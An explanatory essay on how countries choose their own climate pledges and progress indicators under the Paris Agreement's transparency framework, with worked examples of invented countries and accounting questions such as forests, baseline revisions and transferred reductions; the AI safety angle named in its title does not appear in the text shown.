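# Tracking unlike climate pledges with self-chosen indicators, and what this implies for AI safety pledges

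## How countries pledge and report under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement is a climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015 under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Nearly every state and the European Union have joined it, though the United States left in January 2026. Its members, called "Parties", aim to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C (UNFCCC, *Paris Agreement*).

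Under the Paris Agreement, each Party writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), rather than being assigned an emissions cut, and renews it every five years. By 9 November 2026, 163 Parties had communicated an NDC for the next cycle, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text at COP31, that year's UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. The conference failed to adopt the text for reasons unrelated to the count, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) recounts.

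A Party chooses the form of its pledge as well as the size, and the forms differ a good deal:

- **A cut from a base year:** emissions in 2030 will be, say, 40 per cent lower than in 1990.
- **A fixed level:** emissions in the target year will not exceed a stated number of tonnes.
- **A cut below a projected baseline:** emissions will be lower than a forecast of where they would otherwise have gone.
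- **A cut in emissions per unit of GDP:** total emissions may still rise if the economy grows fast enough.
- **An emissions budget:** a ceiling on the sum of emissions over several years.
- **A renewable energy share:** a percentage of electricity or energy use, with no figure for emissions at all.
- **A list of policies:** measures that the government promises to carry out.

The UNFCCC secretariat's survey of national reports, *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025), sorts the pledges into emission targets, targets for other outcomes (more forest area, for example) and promises of particular actions. The promises of action include plans to diversify an economy or adapt to a warmer climate, with lower emissions as a side benefit. One NDC can contain several of these types of pledge.

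Even a pledge stated in tonnes can be hard to interpret. Türkiye's net emissions in 2018 were 458.8 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts all greenhouse gases into an amount of carbon dioxide. According to Down To Earth's *COP30 Diary (November 10, 2025)* (2025), the country intends to limit them to 643 million tonnes in 2035, against a projection of 1,109 million. That target is 42 per cent below the projection but 40 per cent above the 2018 level, and Türkiye was free to express its pledge either way.

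### Why each country writes its own pledge

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, governments negotiated a binding emission target for each developed country. Each target limited a country's average annual emissions over 2008 to 2012 to a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The percentages varied, but all the targets used the same unit and accounting. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

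A treaty for all countries could hardly repeat that design. An absolute cut is a very different demand on a rich economy with falling emissions than on a poor one still building its power grid, and the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" recurs through the Paris text. Article 4 does contain a preference for absolute targets that cover the whole economy. Developed countries "should" keep taking the lead with such targets, and developing countries are encouraged to move toward them over time. But "should" is weaker than "shall" in a treaty, and no Party can hold another to a particular type of target.

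The duties that Article 4 imposes with the stronger verb "shall" are mostly procedural. Each Party must prepare, communicate and maintain an NDC "that it intends to achieve", and must pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it. This wording does not require the Party to reach its target. Each new NDC is to go beyond the last one and reflect the Party's "highest possible ambition", which in practice the Party judges for itself. The Party must also explain its pledge clearly enough for others to understand it, and account for it afterwards.

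Governments choose their own pledges under the Paris Agreement, but Article 13 limits their control over whether the world can see their progress. It sets up the enhanced transparency framework, the Agreement's system of reporting and review, "to build mutual trust and confidence". Every Party must regularly provide a national count of its greenhouse gases and the information needed to track progress on its NDC. International experts then review the information, and other Parties can question it in a public session.

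Countries did not give up much. Article 13 also requires the framework to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and to respect national sovereignty, and the committee that handles compliance under Article 15 cannot punish countries either. Any pressure has to come through publicity, from other governments or from voters and campaigners at home who read the reports.

When the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015, developed countries were already filing biennial reports and developing countries were filing biennial update reports, with separate requirements and a separate kind of review for each group. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American think tank, describes in *The Enhanced Transparency Framework* how one set of guidelines for all Parties has replaced these two tracks, with some leeway for developing countries that lack capacity. Countries thus adopted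 a shared form of report at about the time they gave up Kyoto's shared form of target.

### The treaty, Katowice and Glasgow

The rules for these reports accumulated over several years. The 2015 treaty has little detail. It contains the duty to report, and it left the common "modalities, procedures and guidelines" to the first session of the CMA, the formal meeting of the Parties to the Paris Agreement. (Decision numbers follow from this: 18/CMA.1 is the eighteenth decision of the CMA's first session.)

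The CMA completed most of that work in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. The reporting rules are in the annex to Decision 18/CMA.1, the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). They require each Party to describe its NDC, name the indicators it will use to track progress, and report the values of those indicators in a table called the structured summary. The annex's guiding principles include both respect for national sovereignty and "comparability". These two aims are in tension, and much of what is peculiar about the system comes from trying to honour both.

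A companion decision from the same session, 4/CMA.1, covers the pledges themselves. This decision, the UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018), has two annexes. One lists what a Party must explain, where applicable, when it communicates an NDC: the reference point (the starting value it measures from), the time frame, the sectors and gases covered, the planning process, the assumptions and methods, why the Party considers the pledge fair and ambitious, and how the pledge serves the aims of the Convention. The other gives accounting guidance on how to count emissions and removals toward the pledge. Neither annex is compulsory until a Party's second NDC.

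In Glasgow in November 2021, the CMA adopted the reporting forms in decision 5/CMA.3, which the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2022) reproduces. The decision contains common tables for greenhouse gas figures, progress on NDCs, and financial and other support, along with standard outlines for the reports and a training programme for reviewers. The tables for NDC progress have an empty cell where each Party writes the name of its own indicator. Three years later, in Baku, negotiators settled the remaining details on reporting carbon trades between countries.

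The Parties have to review the reporting rules by 2028. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) points out that the present rules stay in use if the Parties cannot agree on changes. The rules would then not reflect lessons from the first rounds of reporting.

Katowice also left open a basic design question, whether there should be further guidance on the "features" of an NDC, the characteristics every pledge should have. Governments took it up again in Antalya. Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, written for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, describes heated exchanges. The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and others wanted future NDCs to be quantifiable and comparable, arguing that otherwise nobody can assess what cuts countries are making. China, speaking for a group of like-minded developing countries, replied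 that the Paris Agreement already contains the guidance and that the talks were not the place to renegotiate it. Egypt objected that there is no definition of an NDC "aligned" with 1.5 °C.

The Alliance of Small Island States and the Least Developed Countries group sided with the EU on comparability, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries. Their members have the most to lose if the pledges together fall short. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the Parties reached no consensus and that the item passes automatically to the next session. For now, each country still decides the form of its own pledge.

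### What a biennial transparency report contains, and when it is due

A Party reports in its biennial transparency report (BTR). The UNFCCC reporting rules use "shall" for the parts of the report that are required and "should" for those that are recommended.

| Part of the report | Who reports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas inventory | Every Party | Mandatory |
| Progress on the NDC | Every Party | Mandatory |
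| Climate impacts and adaptation | Every Party | Recommended |
| Finance, technology and capacity-building support given to developing countries | Developed countries | Mandatory |
| The same kinds of support, from other Parties that give it | Other donor Parties | Recommended |
| Support needed and received | Developing countries | Recommended |

In the part on the NDC, a Party describes its national circumstances and institutions, sets out its climate policies and, where it can, projects its future emissions. It may file the inventory in the BTR or as a separate document.

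The first BTRs were due by 31 December 2024. The second are due by 31 December 2026 (UNFCCC, *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*, 2026), and later ones are due every two years after that. The least developed countries and small island developing states may report at their discretion, so even the mandatory rows of the table are optional for them.

Under the UNFCCC decision from Glasgow, the secretariat had until June 2024 to finish the software for the common tables, only half a year before the first reports were due. If the software was late, parties could submit their tables late by up to the same delay. C2ES notes complaints that delays with these tools affected the first round.

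Developed countries must also submit a greenhouse gas inventory every year, on a schedule that predates the Paris Agreement. The secretariat's page for the second reports therefore already listed inventories from Norway, Australia, Japan and others in May 2026, seven months before the BTR deadline.

The latest year in a BTR's inventory may be up to two years before the date of submission, so the reports due at the end of 2024 could stop at 2022. BTRs feed into the global stocktake, a collective assessment every five years of the Parties' progress toward the Agreement's goals. The first stocktake took place in 2023, before any BTR was due, and the second will conclude in 2028.

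### The greenhouse gas inventory and CO2 equivalent

The inventory is the most standardised part of the system. It counts the greenhouse gases that human activity in a country releases, and those that forests and other "sinks" remove, across energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste. Every Party must use the 2006 guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. A country may substitute its own method where that suits its circumstances better, as long as it explains the method and keeps it consistent with the guidelines.

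Countries estimate most of these emissions instead of measuring them directly. Statisticians take a quantity such as the litres of diesel sold in a year and multiply it by an emission factor, the amount of gas released when a litre burns. The guidelines group methods into tiers, ranging from default factors that any country can use to methods that require detailed national data. A Party short of resources may use the simplest tier if it documents why. Parties must normally report emissions for every year from 1990 onward. When a Party improves a method, it must also recalculate earlier years so that the change in method is not mistaken for a change in emissions. Parties must also estimate how uncertain their results are.

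The count covers seven gases or groups of gases: carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, sulphur hexafluoride, nitrogen trifluoride and two families of fluorinated chemicals. A tonne of one does not warm the planet as much as a tonne of another, so adding up the raw tonnes would mean little. The conversion into CO2 equivalent solves this by weighting each gas with its global warming potential (GWP), which compares the heat that a tonne of the gas traps over a set period with the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps:

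*total in CO2 equivalent = (tonnes of gas 1 × GWP of gas 1) + (tonnes of gas 2 × GWP of gas 2) + …*

The Parties agreed to report emissions using the 100-year global warming potentials in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, which are 28 for methane and 265 for nitrous oxide. A country that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 10 tonnes of methane and 1 tonne of nitrous oxide therefore reports 1,000 + 280 + 265 = 1,545 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

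The 100-year period is a convention. Methane breaks down fast, so its value is higher over a shorter period. The same IPCC report gives a value of 84 over 20 years, which would make a cattle-farming country look much worse beside one that burns coal. Parties may publish supplementary figures on other scales, but they must use the agreed one for the total. The unit works as a common measure partly because governments agreed on one period and specified the IPCC table that the values come from.

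A Party whose pledge is stated in emissions can often take its progress figures almost directly from the inventory. A Party that pledged a renewable energy share or a list of policies must file the same inventory, with the same gases and the same weights, but nobody can tell from it whether that pledge is on track.

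## How a self-chosen indicator measures progress on a pledge

Each Party picks its own indicators of progress, and paragraphs 64 to 79 of the UNFCCC reporting rules set out what it must do with them.

### What counts as an indicator

Paragraph 65 defines an indicator as whatever a Party has selected to track progress toward implementing and achieving its NDC. A Party may choose one indicator or several, and each must be relevant to the NDC but may be quantitative or qualitative. There is no approved list, but paragraph 66 gives examples of what indicators "could include", among them net emissions, the percentage cut in emissions per unit of GDP, hectares of reforestation, the share of non-fossil fuel in energy consumption, and qualitative signs of how a specific policy is progressing.

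A Party's indicators only have to be relevant to its NDC. Paragraph 76 requires the Party to describe how each indicator relates to the NDC, and the reviewers who later read that description may not question the choice. Advisers to governments tend to recommend stricter criteria. *Indicators for Tracking NDC Progress* (Leonardi, Romano and Vitullo, 2026), a guide for officials who write these reports, recommends indicators that are also measurable, feasible and consistent with the greenhouse gas inventory. This advice is sensible, but the rules still allow a government to choose an indicator that is hard to measure.

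Suppose Country A emitted 100 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 equivalent in 2020 and has pledged to emit no more than 60 Mt in 2030. Its indicator is annual net emissions. The target is the value A wants the indicator to reach, 60 Mt in 2030, and the reference point is the value it started from, 100 Mt in 2020. If A introduces a carbon tax, that is a policy measure, an action the government takes to try to lower the indicator.

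One of the example indicators in paragraph 66, "carbon neutrality", sounds more like a target. But the rules keep policies separate from indicators. A Party reports its policies under paragraphs 80 to 87, in a separate table that gives each policy's name, objective, type, status, start year and responsible body and, where possible, an estimate of the emissions it saves. Country A could list many new laws there and still have to report that its emissions had not changed.

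Some Parties also report supporting indicators, which have no direct link to the target but matter for a sector or a policy. A country with an emissions target might also report the number of electric cars on its roads. When the UNFCCC secretariat assessed the first reports, it counted only the key indicators for these Parties. Otherwise a country could have offset poor progress on its pledge with good results on measures the pledge didn't cover.

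### From the pledge to the verdict

Under paragraph 64, a Party first describes its pledge, the NDC "against which progress will be tracked". The description covers the type of target, whether it applies to a single year or several, the reference point and its value, the period for carrying out the pledge, the sectors and gases covered, and any plan to use carbon credits from other countries. The Party need only include the items that apply to its NDC.

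The Party then names its indicators. It must define any terms needed to understand them and describe its methods, including data sources, models and assumptions where these are available. It must also explain how each year's method is consistent with the one it used when it communicated the NDC. Otherwise, a government could promise a cut measured in one way and report a cut measured in another. Other duties in these paragraphs, such as showing that nobody has counted the same reduction twice, belong to the accounting rules.

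The Party then reports the indicator's values. Paragraph 67 requires the value at the reference point, which the Party must update if it later recalculates its inventory. Paragraph 68 requires the most recent value for each reporting year of the implementation period. For most Parties that period runs from 2021 to 2030, so the first reports were supposed to give values for 2021 and 2022, and each later report extends the series.

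Under paragraph 69, the Party compares the indicator's latest value with the reference point, which is where the country started. The rules do not require the Party to calculate in each report how far it still has to go. Country A, at 90 Mt in 2024, satisfies the paragraph by reporting that its emissions are 10 per cent below the 2020 level.

Under paragraph 70, the first biennial transparency report that contains information on the end year of the NDC must include the Party's own assessment of whether it has achieved its target. For a pledge that ends in 2030, this will normally be the report due by the end of 2032, because the inventory may lag by up to two years.

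Parties must publish projections, including projections of their key indicators, though developing countries have some leeway. Paragraph 93 bars Parties from using emission projections to assess progress, so country A cannot claim credit in 2026 for cuts that its models predict for 2029. The one exception is for a Party that has named a projection as its baseline. That projection is then its reference point, so all the progress it reports depends on a forecast.

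Under paragraph 78, Parties whose NDCs consist of plans to adapt to climate change or diversify their economies must also report what they are doing about the social and economic consequences of "response measures". This is the UN term for climate policies, whose side effects can include a fall in demand for a country's oil.

### The structured summary, column by column

All of this goes into the structured summary. Decision 5/CMA.3, the UNFCCC's *Guidance for operationalizing the modalities, procedures and guidelines* (2022), divides it into four tables. The first describes the indicators, the second holds definitions, and the third, much the longest of these three, covers methods and accounting. They contain mostly text. Table 4 puts the values side by side, and country A might fill it in for its 2026 report like this:

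| Column of table 4 | What the Party enters | Country A's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Row heading | Name of the indicator | Annual net emissions |
| Unit, "as applicable" | Unit of measurement, if there is one | Mt CO2 equivalent |
| Reference point, level, baseline, base year or starting point | The value to compare with | 100 (2020) |
| Implementation period, one column per year | The value for each year so far, up to the end year | 98, 96, 93, 90 (2021 to 2024) |
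| Target level | The value the Party has promised | 60 |
| Target year or period | When it is to reach that value | 2030 |
| Progress made towards the NDC | The result of comparing the latest value with the reference point | 10 Mt, or 10 per cent, below 2020 |

The template prescribes no formula for the last column. A Party can enter a difference, a percentage or a sentence.

Below the indicators, one row gives the total emissions and removals that the NDC covers, "where applicable", and another gives the contribution of forests and other land use if the totals leave it out. Parties that trade carbon credits then fill in a long block of rows. In the final rows, for the end-year assessment, the Party restates its target, repeats the reference value, gives the final value and compares them. The last cell reads "Achievement of NDC: {yes/no, explanation}".

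Parties may add rows to the table for more indicators, delete rows that do not apply to their NDC, and fill in a separate copy for each target.

An earlier design had more columns. In June 2021 Xiang Gao of China and Helen Plume of New Zealand, who were co-facilitating the technical talks, circulated options in a note, *Common tabular formats for the electronic reporting of the information* (Gao and Plume, 2021). The options separated progress in implementing an NDC from progress in achieving it. They also split the target columns into unconditional targets and conditional ones, which a country promises to meet only if it receives support from abroad. The final table has a single column for progress, and a Party may explain its conditional targets in a notes box underneath. Readers therefore have to look in the notes or the report itself to compare what a country will do alone with what it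 would do with help.

### The dispute over a narrative format

Governments almost failed to agree that a table was required. Paragraph 79 of the reporting rules requires the information "in a narrative and common tabular format, as applicable". This could mean that every Party must use both formats or, if the emphasis is on "as applicable", that each Party uses whichever format applies to it.

The climate talks' technical body had been assigned to draft the tables in time for the Glasgow conference in November 2021 (C2ES, *Transparency of Action Issues for COP 26*, 2021). By June, Parties openly disagreed about whether the structured summary had to be a table. Gao and Plume recorded the view of some Parties that it "is not necessarily and only a table". One group had proposed letting each country combine tables, graphs and text as it chose. Others objected that the technical body's mandate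 was only to develop common tables.

The UNFCCC's *Co-Chairs' Summary of the Presidencies' Consultations on the Enhanced Transparency Framework* (2021) reports that when heads of delegation discussed the matter in September, most named format as the main obstacle to finishing the structured summary. Supporters of a free choice of format argued that content matters more than format, and that if indicators can be qualitative, a country should be able to report them in the form that suits its NDC. They also wanted formats simple enough for countries with little capacity. Most delegations thought the draft tables could already hold every type of NDC, since a country could put text in footnotes and documentation boxes or refer readers to its main report. Some complained that their opponents were reopening what everyone had agreed in Katowice.

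I think both sides had a point here.

A table with a column for every year is poorly suited to describing a law's progress, but it makes omissions obvious. If a government has no figure for 2023, the cell for that year is empty, whereas in a narrative the government can write about 2022 instead.

Negotiators in Glasgow did not settle until the last days whether countries could report the structured summary in another format. The UNFCCC's *Draft CMA decision on methodological issues under the Paris Agreement* (2021), dated 6 November, included a clause under which the summary "may instead be reported in other formats, including in narrative format". The clause was in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed in UN drafts, and it was still there in the draft of 12 November.

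It is missing from the final decision. Paragraph 4 of decision 5/CMA.3 reaffirms paragraph 79 and notes that information in the tables "may be further complemented by other formats", so a Party can add a narrative to the table but has no express permission to replace the table with one. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Glasgow Climate Change Conference* (2021) reports that this completed the transparency framework. The words "as applicable" remained, however, and some Parties later left table 4 blank or omitted it from their first reports.

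### Three countries, each with its own yardstick

The table contains three values for a typical numerical target: the reference value R, the latest value I and the target T. A simple fraction combines them:

*share of the way to the target = (R − I) / (R − T)*

The result is 0 at the reference point, 1 at the target, and negative if the indicator has moved the wrong way. The rules do not require Parties to calculate this fraction, but it shows what one can and cannot learn from the three values.

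For country A the fraction is (100 − 90) / (100 − 60) = 10/40, so A is 25 per cent of the way to its target.

Country C, also invented, has pledged to raise the renewable share of its electricity from 20 per cent to 40 per cent by 2030, and has reached 28 per cent. The fraction is (20 − 28) / (20 − 40) = −8/−20, so the country is 40 per cent of the way to its target. The two minus signs cancel, so the formula works whether the indicator is meant to rise or fall.

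C's emissions may have risen or fallen over the same period. Suppose its power stations generated 100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020 and 125 in 2024. Renewable output then rose from 20 to 35 terawatt-hours, and output from other sources rose from 80 to 90. If those other sources are coal and gas, C burned more fuel even though its indicator improved.

Country B emitted 100 Mt in 2020. Its government projected that without new policies emissions would reach 120 Mt in 2024 and 150 Mt in 2030, and it pledged to keep 2030 emissions 20 per cent below that projection, at 120 Mt. For a target of this type, the UNFCCC secretariat compares the indicator with the baseline for the same year. B emitted 115 Mt in 2024, 5 Mt below its baseline, so it shows progress even though its emissions have risen by 15 per cent since 2020. They could rise by another 5 Mt and B would still meet its pledge. The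 secretariat notes that baseline targets usually allow emissions to grow. Türkiye's 2035 target is also set below a baseline and allows growth.

The fraction for B depends heavily on what one takes as the reference value:

- **The projection for 2024:** with a target 20 per cent below it, or 96 Mt, the fraction is (120 − 115) / (120 − 96), about 21 per cent.
- **Actual emissions in 2020:** the fraction is (100 − 115) / (100 − 120), or 75 per cent, which treats a rise toward a higher ceiling as an achievement.
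- **The projection for 2030:** the fraction is (150 − 115) / (150 − 120), about 117 per cent, as if B had finished the job six years early.

Only the calculation with the 2024 projection compares values from the same year, but it applies the 2030 percentage early. It also relies on the forecast, so if the forecasters overestimated B's economic growth, B could be 5 Mt below the baseline without having done anything to cut emissions.

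| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Annual emissions | Annual emissions against a projection | Renewable share of electricity |
| Reference value | 100 Mt | 120 Mt (projected for 2024) | 20% |
| Value in 2024 | 90 Mt | 115 Mt | 28% |
| Target for 2030 | 60 Mt | 120 Mt (20% below a projected 150 Mt) | 40% |
| Progress on its own terms | 25% of the way | 5 Mt below the projection | 40% of the way |
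| Change in emissions since 2020 | Down 10% | Up 15% | Not known from the indicator |

A voter in country A can see from this that A has covered a quarter of the distance to its target in four of the ten years. It has been cutting 2.5 Mt a year and must now cut 5 Mt a year to reach 60 Mt in time. The rules do not assume that progress is steady, and there may be good reasons for a slow start, but A's government will have to give them. The yearly columns also show the trend. If A had emitted 88 Mt in 2023 and 90 Mt in 2024, it would still be 25 per cent of the way to its target, but moving away from it. The secretariat considers both such trends and the distance from the reference point.

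C's 40 per cent and A's 25 per cent are hard to compare because they are fractions of different things and depend on how much each country promised. A weaker pledge makes a country look more successful. If A had pledged to reach only 80 Mt, the same 90 Mt would put it 50 per cent of the way to its target. A convenient base year can have the same effect. If A had emitted 110 Mt in some earlier year and measured from there, it would be 40 per cent of the way to 60 Mt, level with C, without any further cuts.

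A reader can learn more from the greenhouse gas inventories, which every Party compiles by the same methods. These would show that A's emissions fell, that B's rose, and what happened in C, but not which country did more. A's emissions may have fallen by 10 Mt because of a recession, while B may be a poor country that built wind farms at great expense and still could not keep up with demand. Judging effort requires knowing what each country could afford and what would have happened otherwise. Governments disagree about both, and a common unit does not resolve the disagreement, but they need one to establish the facts they are disagreeing about.

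### Pledges that do not fit the comparison

The fraction needs a reference value and a target value, and some pledges lack one or both. An emissions budget, for example, has no single level to reach, so the secretariat compares the share of the budget a country has used with the share of the period that has passed. A country with a budget of 800 Mt for ten years would be on course if it had used 160 Mt after two years, and slightly over if it had used 170 Mt.

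Progress towards a peaking target is harder to measure. China, for instance, pledged in 2021 that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030. The natural indicator is annual carbon dioxide emissions, which meets the definition in paragraph 65 because it is relevant to the pledge and is a number. But the UNFCCC secretariat treats the reference point as not applicable to targets of this type. A Party could report its emissions in a starting year, but the figure would not help much, because a peaking target allows emissions to rise for a while. If emissions rose by 3 per cent last year, the country may be approaching its peak as planned or heading well past it.

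Usually there is no target value either, since Parties tend to report the year of the expected peak and not its height. The secretariat concludes that one can assess whether a country has achieved such a target, but not its progress toward it. Even confirming achievement takes several more years of data, because a fall in emissions after 2028 could be the start of a lasting decline or just the result of a mild winter and a weak economy.

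The secretariat treats fixed-level targets as having no reference point either, but they include a number, so one can at least measure how far there is left to go.

Some pledges are to carry out a policy, such as an energy efficiency code for new buildings. Leonardi and colleagues suggest that a Party can track such a pledge by the policy's status or its estimated effect on emissions. The reporting rules already supply three terms for status in the separate table of policies: planned, adopted and implemented. The Party can enter "planned" as its reference point, "adopted" as its latest value and "implemented" as its target. The unit column stays empty, but readers can still see that the policy has moved forward.

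It is less clear how far the country has moved, because nothing justifies treating the steps between stages as equal. Scoring the stages 0, 1 and 2 therefore wouldn't show that the country is halfway there. Passing the code through parliament may have been harder than training thousands of inspectors, or much easier. An estimate of the emissions saved would give a proper number, but it would depend on a guess about what builders would have done without the code.

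The final yes-or-no verdict suits this pledge fairly well because a building code is either in force or not. But a country could truthfully report "implemented" for a code that no inspector enforces. A better indicator might be the share of new buildings that pass inspection, which the country may choose but isn't required to use.

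## What the accounting guidance fixes and what it leaves to each country

After a country chooses an indicator, it still has to decide what to include in it. A country that reports its annual emissions, for example, has to decide whether to include its forests and how to treat a reduction it has sold to another country. Accounting means the rules for deciding what counts toward a pledge. *Accounting for Nationally Determined Contributions* (Blank, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), a guide for governments, defines it as the process, rules and principles for determining whether, rather than how, a country has achieved its target.

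A country's inventory, indicator and accounted total can all differ. Suppose its inventory shows that it emitted 90 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 equivalent in 2030. Its pledge covers only energy and industry, which emitted 75 Mt, so its indicator is 75 Mt. It has also sold 3 Mt of reductions abroad. It adds these to its indicator to get an accounted total of 78 Mt, which it has to compare with its target.

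Under Article 4.13 of the Paris Agreement, Parties "shall account for their nationally determined contributions". In counting emissions and removals, they must promote environmental integrity, transparency, accuracy, completeness, comparability and consistency, and avoid double counting. This obligation is new for most governments, because under Kyoto only developed countries with targets had to account for them. The Katowice decisions do not define "environmental integrity". Blank and colleagues suggest that it could mean that actual emissions are no higher than the emissions countries account for.

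### The four elements of annex II

The accounting guidance, annex II to decision 4/CMA.1, takes up less than two pages. Its four headings come from a list that governments drew up in Paris in 2015.

Under the first, Parties count emissions and removals with methods and metrics that the IPCC has assessed and the CMA has adopted. A Party with a pledge in tonnes uses the same methods and global warming potentials as in its inventory. If a pledge does not fit the IPCC's methods, such as a list of policies, the Party provides information on its own methodology instead.

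The second heading is consistency between the pledge and the later reports on it. A Party keeps to the same scope, definitions, data sources, metrics and assumptions throughout. Any technical change to a reference point or projection should reflect either a revision of the Party's inventory or an improvement in accuracy that keeps the method consistent. The Party must also strive not to overestimate or underestimate the projected emissions it uses for accounting, which matters most for pledges measured from a baseline.

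Under the third, Parties "strive to include" all categories of emissions and removals in their pledges. This requires only effort, but once a Party has included a source or sink, it must continue to include it. A government that includes landfills in its pledge while their emissions are falling cannot drop them when the emissions start to rise.

Under the fourth element, which is a single line, a Party explains why it has left out any category. The guidance doesn't list acceptable reasons. Emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping are outside every country's total, because the UNFCCC (2018) reporting rules keep them in separate entries.

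### When the guidance becomes compulsory

Annex II is optional for a Party's first NDC, including any update to it, and compulsory from the second NDC onward. The duty to avoid double counting under Article 4.13 already applies to first NDCs. For its first NDC, a Party must also describe its accounting approach and explain how that approach is consistent with Article 4.13.

Four days after the Katowice decisions, Raman explained in *The key decisions on the Paris Agreement implementation rules*, written for Third World Network, that for most countries the guidance applies only to pledges from 2031 onward. This is because most first pledges run from 2021 to 2030 (Raman names the United States and the Marshall Islands as exceptions).

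Emissions data may lag by two years, so most countries will not have to show emissions counted under annex II until the report due by the end of 2034.

Annex I, on what a Party must explain about its pledge, applies from the moment the Party communicates a second NDC. Countries that have already submitted pledges for the years after 2030 therefore had to follow it. For a numerical pledge, the details that UNFCCC annex I requires include:

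- the value of the indicator in the reference year, and the source of the data
- the target as a number relative to that value, such as a percentage cut
- the circumstances in which the Party may later change the reference value
- how the Party constructed any baseline, including its main assumptions and models
- its approach to fires, timber and ageing forests, where these matter
- whether it intends to use reductions from other countries.

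All this applies only "as applicable" to the pledge. If a government has pledged a set of policies for which a reference value makes no sense, it provides "other relevant information" instead.

### Forests and land use

Forests can absorb a large share of a country's emissions, so the decision to count them can determine whether the country meets its target. Country D, for example, has pledged to cut emissions by 20 per cent between 2020 and 2030. Its power stations, farms and factories emitted 100 Mt in 2020 and 92 Mt in 2030. Its forests absorbed 10 Mt in 2020 and 20 Mt in 2030.

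| How D counts its forests | 2020 | 2030 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 Mt | 92 Mt | Down 8% |
| In both years | 90 Mt | 72 Mt | Down 20% |
| Only in 2030 | 100 Mt | 72 Mt | Down 28% |

D has missed its target badly, met it exactly or comfortably beaten it, and the atmosphere is the same in all three cases.

Annex II does not clearly forbid any of these methods. If D leaves forests out, it must explain why. Counting forests only in 2030 looks the least defensible. D still satisfies the rule on consistent scope if it announces this method in advance, because the rule concerns consistency between the pledge and the later reports, though one could argue for a stricter reading. New Zealand's 2030 pledge takes this form, comparing net emissions in 2030 with gross emissions in 2005.

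A country that counts forests in both years still has choices to make. Suppose a wildfire in D releases 6 Mt in 2030. If D counts these emissions, its cut shrinks from 20 per cent to 13 per cent. D may instead treat the fire as a natural disturbance and leave the emissions out, but then it also has to account for the carbon that the burned land absorbs as trees grow back, so that it doesn't take credit for the regrowth while ignoring the fire.

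A forest planted all at once absorbs less carbon as it ages, whatever the present government does, and a country may also adjust its accounts for this. Timber raises the question of whether to count its carbon as emitted when someone cuts down the tree or decades later, when the house built from it is demolished, possibly in another country.

The guidance requires each country to describe its approach to fires, tree age and timber, and for the first two to explain, "as appropriate", how that approach fits IPCC guidance. The inventory rules are stricter about timber. A country that chooses its own approach must also publish figures under the "production approach", which tracks wood from the country's own trees even after export. This gives readers one set of timber figures that they can compare across countries.

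Blank and colleagues leave these land-use questions to a separate guide. Most countries have to answer them, since 60 of the 79 Parties in the UNFCCC secretariat's survey of the first reports counted land use toward their pledges or had targets for it.

### Recalculating the reference year

Governments revise old emissions figures as their data improve. Country A, from the previous section, emitted 100 Mt in 2020 and 90 Mt in 2024, and has to reach 60 Mt in 2030. Suppose its statisticians discover that gas pipelines have been leaking more methane than previously estimated, enough to add 10 Mt of CO2 equivalent to every year's emissions.

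If A corrected only the 2020 figure, it could report a fall from 110 Mt to 90 Mt, or 18 per cent. The recalculation rules prevent this by requiring A to correct both years, which gives the true fall from 110 Mt to 100 Mt, or 9 per cent.

The effect on the target depends on how A worded its pledge. If A promised to emit no more than 60 Mt, the target stays at 60 Mt and A now has 40 Mt left to cut instead of 30 Mt. If it promised to emit 40 per cent less than in 2020, the target rises to 66 Mt and A has 34 Mt left to cut. Revisions can also make a percentage target stricter. In an example from Blank and colleagues, the reference value falls from 101 Mt to 100 Mt, which would lower the target for a 20 per cent cut from 80.8 Mt to 80 Mt.

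A change in global warming potentials can have a similar effect. Since annex II is optional for first NDCs, a country may still account for its first NDC with older values than it uses in its inventory. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report gave methane a value of 25, so a country that emits 1 Mt of methane could count it as 25 Mt of CO2 equivalent under its pledge and as 28 Mt in its inventory. Blank and colleagues recommend switching to the newer values when updating a first NDC.

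Pledges to cut emissions below a projected baseline leave more room for revision, because the reference value is a forecast. Country B promised to emit 20 per cent less in 2030 than a projected 150 Mt, so its target was 120 Mt. If its economy grows more slowly than expected, rerunning the model with the actual growth rate might lower the baseline to 135 Mt and the target to 108 Mt. If B then emits 115 Mt in 2030, it has kept its pledge under the original baseline but broken it under the new one.

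Large errors of this kind are likely. Blank and colleagues cite a typical error of 1.6 percentage points in two-year forecasts of economic growth by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund, while most baselines look 10 to 15 years ahead. They call the choice between a fixed and an updated baseline political. A fixed baseline lets other countries know what level of emissions B has promised, but it may reward B for a recession. An updated baseline makes B less exposed to bad luck but leaves other countries less sure what the pledges add up to. Whichever a country chooses, Blank and colleagues want it to define in advance the circumstances that would justify an update, so that it cannot revise the baseline when it is about to miss its target.

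### Selling a reduction abroad

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement allows one country to pay for an emissions reduction in another and count it toward its own pledge. Such a reduction is officially called an internationally transferred mitigation outcome. If the selling country also counts the reduction toward its pledge, it is counted twice.

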